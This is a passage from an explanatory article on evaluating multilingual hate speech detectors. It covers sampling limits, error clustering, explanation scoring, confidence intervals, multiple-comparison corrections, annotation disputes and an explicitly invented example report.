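The first cause Tonneau and colleagues identify is that detectors confuse offensive speech with hateful speech. In the follow-up, on average 38% of the tweets that the best detectors scored in the top 0.5% for hatefulness were offensive rather than hateful. Real traffic contains far more swearing than hate, so even a modest tendency to flag swearing produces more false alarms than correct flags. Detectors may learn this confusion from training data that merges the two classes. Other false alarms came from tweets that quoted hate or were ambiguous without context.

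The second cause is a mismatch between the groups targeted in academic datasets and those that people attack most often in practice. Overall recall is an average over target groups, weighted by each group's share of the hate. Suppose that a detector catches 90% of hate against group A and 30% of hate against group B. If 80% of the hateful test posts attack A, its recall on the test is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

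If 80% of the hate on the platform attacks B, the same detector has a recall there of

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Collecting more posts with the same keywords would not fix this, because the new posts would have much the same targets as the old ones. Reporting recall for each target group would reveal the problem, if the test set has enough posts about each one.

### What a random sample is too small to show

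A random sample gives the best estimate of how many of a detector's flags would be wrong in ordinary use, but it is a poor way to test how the detector handles a particular slur. Each sample in *HateDay* contains between 31 and 430 hateful tweets. The Portuguese sample in the follow-up contains 32, so a slur or a kind of sarcasm found in one hateful tweet in twenty would appear there once or twice.

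Even overall recall is imprecise with so few posts. If a detector caught 16 of the 32 hateful Portuguese tweets, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 34% to 66%. To find 50 uses of the slur, a team would need about 1,000 hateful tweets, or about 900,000 random ones. With three annotators per tweet, that is 2.7 million labels for one slur in one language. The follow-up needed 1.6 million labels for its entire dataset, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* describes this as the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research.

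A random sample therefore cannot replace functional tests or collections like the Turkish sarcasm set.

A single day is also a narrow sample, since the targets of hate change with the news. The team considered only languages that already had a public academic dataset, and did not include Japanese, although it made up 20.9% of that day's original tweets. The results therefore provide no evidence about honorifics in Japanese or Korean.

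### Automatic removal or human review

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that public detectors are unsuitable for removing hate automatically, and that platforms can moderate a large share of it only with substantial human oversight. The first conclusion still held in the follow-up, which tested GPT-5.1 and found no detector with both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. Newer models may do better, but nobody appears to have published results for them on a random sample like this one.

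The follow-up's results are more encouraging for human review. Although detectors classified tweets badly, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of their scores, so moderators could find much of the hate by reading a small part of the traffic. A simulation of this approach ranked tweets by both hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares within ten minutes). With the number of moderators that Twitter reported in 2023, the system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. This average also hides large differences, since the reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

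Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would have cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost 16.6%. Engagement is cheaper to reduce because 11% of the hateful tweets attracted 80% of it, and two thirds attracted none in the first ten minutes. The team assumed three reviewers per tweet, which raises the cost. But they also assumed reviewers would recognise every hateful tweet they read, which is optimistic given how often the study's own annotators disagreed.

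Human review of this kind can correct false alarms, but it is much less effective at catching misses because the detector's scores still determine the order of the queue. If posts containing an unfamiliar slur or mock praise get low scores, they stay near the bottom, where no moderator reads them.

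## Finding unlisted failures and deciding whether they are real

Functional tests, minimal pairs and slices can measure a failure only after somebody has named it. Error clustering searches for unnamed failures by grouping similar posts and looking for groups that a detector often misclassifies. Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025), in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, tried part of this method in two languages. English speakers could often see what the posts in a group had in common, but Levantine Arabic speakers mostly could not. Clustering also turns up groups that look bad by chance or because their labels are wrong, so each group it finds needs checking.

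### Error clustering step by step

An embedding model first turns each test post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups posts with similar embeddings. K-means, a common choice, starts with a fixed number of centres and assigns each post to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its posts and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For each group, the team calculates the share of hateful posts the classifier missed and the share of harmless posts it flagged, then ranks the groups by each rate. Finally, speakers of the language read the worst groups and suggest what the posts in each have in common.

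The groups need to include posts that the detector got right. Suppose the detector missed 40 of 400 hateful posts about immigrants and 18 of 25 hateful posts with a regional insult. A team that clustered only the errors would see more than twice as many in the first group. But the second group is the real problem, because the detector missed 72% of its posts, compared with 10% of the first group's.

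In a NAACL student workshop paper, Otey and colleagues clustered only the errors. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 85% of 12,289 English posts, and MARBERT, an encoder trained on Arabic dialects, on 85% of 5,754 Levantine tweets. On the remaining posts, the English detector was 89.3% accurate, with 196 errors, and the Levantine detector was 87.9% accurate, with 106 errors.

They grouped these errors using four kinds of embedding, then tested whether people could recognise the groups. Each question showed four posts from one group and an "intruder" from another, and three speakers tried to pick out the intruder. The table shows how often the majority chose correctly.

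| Source of the embedding | English | Levantine Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's last layer | 27.8% | 15.8% |
| A general sentence encoder | 67.6% | 12.5% |
| A language model's notes on the post's linguistic features | 34.3% | 31.6% |
| Sentence encoder and notes combined | 67.6% | 17.6% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

The detector's last layer mostly clustered posts by the labels the detector had given them, which the team already had. The sentence encoder clustered misclassified English posts by the group they targeted. It failed in Levantine Arabic, probably because its Arabic training text was in the formal standard language rather than the dialect. The notes, which were in standard Arabic, did better. However, 31.6% is consistent with six correct answers out of 19, which is too few to rule out guessing.

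Grouping by target can reveal that the detector protects a particular group of people badly, but it may miss errors involving sarcasm or honorifics. Sarcastic posts about refugees and about Jews would probably go into separate groups, each with literal posts on the same topic. A change of honorific that alters only a verb ending might barely change the embedding.

### From a group of posts to a hypothesis

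People can also misread a group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 people looked at groups of photos that two clustering methods had identified as difficult for an image recognition model. They described where they thought the model failed, and the researchers checked each description on a new sample of matching photos. The descriptions were correct more often than when participants saw random errors. However, a description that fitted more of the photos in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. For example, even if most posts in a bad group mention football, the detector may handle other posts about football well.

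People can guide the search as it runs. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a program selects the errors whose grouping is least certain and a person judges whether they belong together. The researchers simulated this on English comments, using existing labels in place of a person's answers. In one setup, the program needed a few hundred labels to recognise comments about women or Christians, but it made little progress with fewer than 1,000 on comments defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. Sarcasm may also be hard to find, because sarcastic posts share few words.

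### HateXScore: checking the reasons

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, score the explanation that a model gives for its decision. The score is the average of four marks between 0 and 1:

- **Conclusion:** the explanation states whether the text is hateful.
- **Quotation:** the explanation quotes words that affected the decision. A program masks the quoted words and measures how much the model's probability of "hateful" changes. For a "hateful" decision, a larger change earns a higher mark.
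- **Target:** the explanation names a protected group from a chosen list, by default the United Nations' list.
- **Consistency:** a "hateful" decision has both a quotation mark of at least 0.3 and a named target. A "non-hateful" decision has neither.

Hu and Lee tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on four English datasets, one Chinese and one Korean. These pairs of models had similar accuracy but very different explanations:

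| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Quotation | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (English) | Qwen-7B | 0.832 | 0.632 | 0.800 |
| HateCheck (English) | Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.551 |
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | GPT-4o | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.906 |
| ToxiCN (Chinese) | Gemma-9B | 0.698 | 0.449 | 0.657 |
| KOLD (Korean) | GPT-4o | 0.741 | 0.792 | 0.942 |
| KOLD (Korean) | Gemma-9B | 0.740 | 0.612 | 0.834 |

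On HateCheck, Mistral was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but its explanations often quoted nothing useful or pointed to words that had little effect on its decision. Accuracy and F1 cannot show this because they measure only its decisions.

The score also helped to find bad labels. One English dataset labels the post "hate white people" as non-hateful, so Gemma-9B was marked wrong for flagging it, although its explanation got the maximum score. Hu and Lee asked three annotators to judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations in English and Chinese. Where the model's answer differed from the label, the annotators agreed with the model's answer 74.8% of the time if the HateXScore was above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. But they saw the model's explanation before deciding, so a persuasive one may have swayed them.

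A high HateXScore does not mean the decision was right. On HASOC, one of the English datasets, GPT-4o scored 0.832 with an accuracy of 0.562. The published formulas also favour flagging. An explanation for a "non-hateful" decision can score at most 0.75, because naming a group earns the target mark but loses the consistency mark. A model that correctly labels counter speech "non-hateful" and names the group the speech defends therefore scores lower than one that flags hate with an equally good explanation.

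### How much can a small slice show?

In the Turkish sarcasm test, the best encoder caught about 35 of 94 hateful sarcastic posts, or 37%. Another 94 such posts would have given a somewhat different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far the 37% could plausibly be from the true rate. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

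The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If a detector catches a share p of n posts, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 35 of 94, it runs from about 28% to 47%, so the encoder very probably misses more than half of such posts. For 4 of 10, it runs from about 17% to 69%. That detector might miss most of the hate in the slice or catch most of it.

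The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For a detector that catches none of 50 posts containing a slur, it gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval is 0% to 7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared the formulas on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even in smaller tests.

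Neither formula works for F1, because F1 is not a simple share of posts. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix and use a Dirichlet distribution to generate thousands of plausible sets of proportions. They compute F1 for each set and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The same method works for macro F1.

Confidence intervals narrow slowly as slices grow. Measuring a recall near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 hateful posts, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 400. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) partly addresses this for groups of fewer than 25, using a regression that also draws on results from other groups. This would help least with a slur that behaves unlike anything else in the test.

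### Seventy cases from ten templates

These intervals are calculated as if each post were independent evidence, but cases from the same template are not independent. Suppose a test fills ten templates with the names of seven groups, giving 70 cases, and the detector catches 28. Treating the cases as independent gives an interval of 29% to 52%. But if the detector either catches or misses all seven versions of each template, the test has only ten independent results, and four of them are catches. The correct interval is 17% to 69%.

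Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the uncertainty from how strongly results agree within each cluster of related questions. One of Miller's examples is MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for the clusters raised the standard error (a measure of uncertainty) from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

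A simple way to get such an interval is to resample whole templates instead of single cases, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes a function for this. This method needs a reasonable number of templates, and Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for clustering still gave unreliable intervals on small tests. Sentences that share a slur also form a cluster, so a test with 200 sentences and only four slurs is weak evidence about a fifth slur, and adding slurs would help more than adding sentences.

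### Why searching produces false alarms

A team that examines enough slices will find one that looks bad even if the detector works equally well everywhere. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99%.

Suppose a detector catches 82% of hateful posts of every kind, and a team sorts 400 hateful posts into 40 groups of ten. The detector has only about a 2% chance of catching five or fewer posts in a particular group, but about a 58% chance of doing so in at least one of the 40 groups. A group with five posts caught would have 50% recall and a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%, which excludes the true rate. If speakers noticed that several of the group's posts were rental adverts, the team might start collecting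 training data for a problem that does not exist.

A correction for multiple comparisons raises the standard of evidence. Holm's method sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large if the slice were no different) from smallest to largest. With 40 slices, the smallest must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices. The medical imaging toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) reduces the number of tests by comparing each group with all the data outside that group, instead of with every other group separately. For ten groups, that means ten tests instead of 45.

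Corrections for multiple testing work only if the team counts every slice it looked at, including those it dismissed at a glance. The team can avoid this problem by writing down its hypothesis, collecting new posts that fit it, and testing only that hypothesis. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched for weak groups in one part of a dataset and tested them on another. Of the groups they found by one measure, 99 of 100 passed on a census dataset with almost 200,000 records, but none of 41 passed on a credit approval dataset with 690 records. A cruder search that looked only for the worst scores mostly returned groups close to the minimum size of 20, and few of them passed.

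If new posts don't confirm a suspected failure, the detector may still classify that slice poorly, especially if there were few posts to test. For a rare slur, speakers of the language may have to write the new posts.

### An error by the detector or by the annotator?

A gap that appears again in fresh data could still come from wrong labels. If reviewers reread the 59 sarcastic posts that the Turkish encoder missed and decided that ten were not hateful, its recall would rise from 37% to 42%. Rereading only the misses can never lower recall, so reviewers should also reread posts that the encoder caught, since some of those labels may be wrong too. They should not know which posts were caught and which were missed.

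Other disputes concern the definition of hate speech. In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested two small models on the English HateCheck using seven definitions. The table shows four of them. The "restrictive" definition requires explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or negative judgement, and the Croatian one, based on criminal law, focuses on public incitement to violence or hatred.

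| Definition | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Llama: hateful missed, of 2,563 | Llama: harmless flagged, of 1,165 | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy | Qwen: hateful missed | Qwen: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84% | 84 | 501 | 86.7% | 133 | 361 |
| Restrictive | 84% | 179 | 424 | 88.0% | 183 | 264 |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 86% | 143 | 368 | 88.8% | 89 | 330 |
| Based on Croatian law | 84% | 53 | 544 | 80.7% | 469 | 249 |

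Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% under all seven definitions, but the kinds of errors it made changed. It missed more than three times as much hate under the restrictive definition as under the Croatian one, and flagged 120 fewer harmless cases. Macro F1, calculated from these counts, was 0.80 under the restrictive definition and 0.78 under the Croatian one. Accuracy on individual tests varied more. With the Reddit definition instead of the basic one, Llama's accuracy rose from 38% to 65% on reclaimed slurs and from 3% to 34% on counter speech that quotes hate, but fell from 95% to 85% on hateful slurs.

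Qwen's overall score was less stable, mainly because the Croatian definition made it miss far more hate. The same definition made Llama flag more content. A model given a definition in its instructions may therefore not apply it as the definition's writers intended.

Dragomir used HateCheck's original labels for every definition, so some of Qwen's 469 misses may be correct under the Croatian definition, since a contemptuous remark is not always incitement. Errors that persist under every definition are better evidence of a fault in the model. Llama got 355 cases wrong under all seven definitions, and 195 of these were counter speech. One example, "Calling women cockroaches is such a horrible thing to do," is not hateful under any reasonable definition.

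To check whether an unclear definition is causing a failure, a team can also add the missing point to the definition and rerun the test. Melis and colleagues found that models made fewer errors on implicit hate when the definition listed coded language, irony and sarcasm as possible forms of hate. The improvement was clearest in Mistral.

### Who should label community language?

Fluency in a language is often not enough to judge a community's words, as the regional insults in Nigeria and the mislabelled slurs in Multilingual HateCheck showed. Hu and Lee point out that annotators also disagreed about reclaimed slurs in HateXplain, an English dataset.

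The people a slur targets are the most likely to know how their community uses it, so they should have a large say in deciding what a post means. But they will not always agree, and one member cannot speak for everyone. If they are a minority of the annotators, majority voting can erase their view. Relying only on community members also makes them read abuse aimed at themselves and may require them to reveal their identity. Participation should therefore be voluntary and paid, and the published data should not identify anyone.

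Annotators who know the community can judge whether a post uses a word with contempt, affection or neither. The platform should separately state in writing, before labelling starts, whether its rules forbid that use. If annotators disagree about the meaning, the team should publish their votes along with the majority label.

### A compact report for one detector

A report on a detector should name the model version, the date, the definition of hate speech and the people who labelled the posts. It should compare slices by recall and false positive rate, not by F1. The results below are invented. The test set has 800 hateful and 3,200 harmless posts, and the detector's overall macro F1 is 0.89. Brackets show 95% Wilson intervals.

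| Slice | Hateful posts caught | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 656 of 800 | 82% (79–85%) | 128 of 3,200 | 4% (3–5%) |
| Contains [slur] | 51 of 60 | 85% (74–92%) | 26 of 40 | 65% (50–78%) |
| Sarcastic | 30 of 80 | 38% (28–48%) | 12 of 120 | 10% (6–17%) |
| Honorific beside a group's name | 4 of 10 | 40% (17–69%) | 3 of 50 | 6% (2–16%) |
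| Rental adverts, found by clustering | 5 of 10 | 50% (24–76%) | 1 of 20 | 5% (1–24%) |
| Rental adverts, fresh posts | 48 of 60 | 80% (68–88%) | 3 of 60 | 5% (2–14%) |

The team chose the slur, sarcasm and honorific slices before testing. The detector recognises the slur but flags most harmless uses of it, and it misses most sarcastic hate. The apparent failure on rental adverts disappeared in fresh posts from outside the original test set. The result for honorifics is too uncertain to act on, so the team next needs to collect about 90 more hateful posts containing honorifics.

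Before retraining the detector, the team should check whether changing the threshold would be enough. Sutariya and Petersen found that a chest X-ray model separated healthy from ill patients about equally well across racial groups, but its false positive rates differed between groups at the same threshold. If the detector already scores hateful uses of the slur higher than harmless ones, a higher threshold for posts containing it would remove many of the false alarms. If the scores overlap, the detector needs training examples of both uses.
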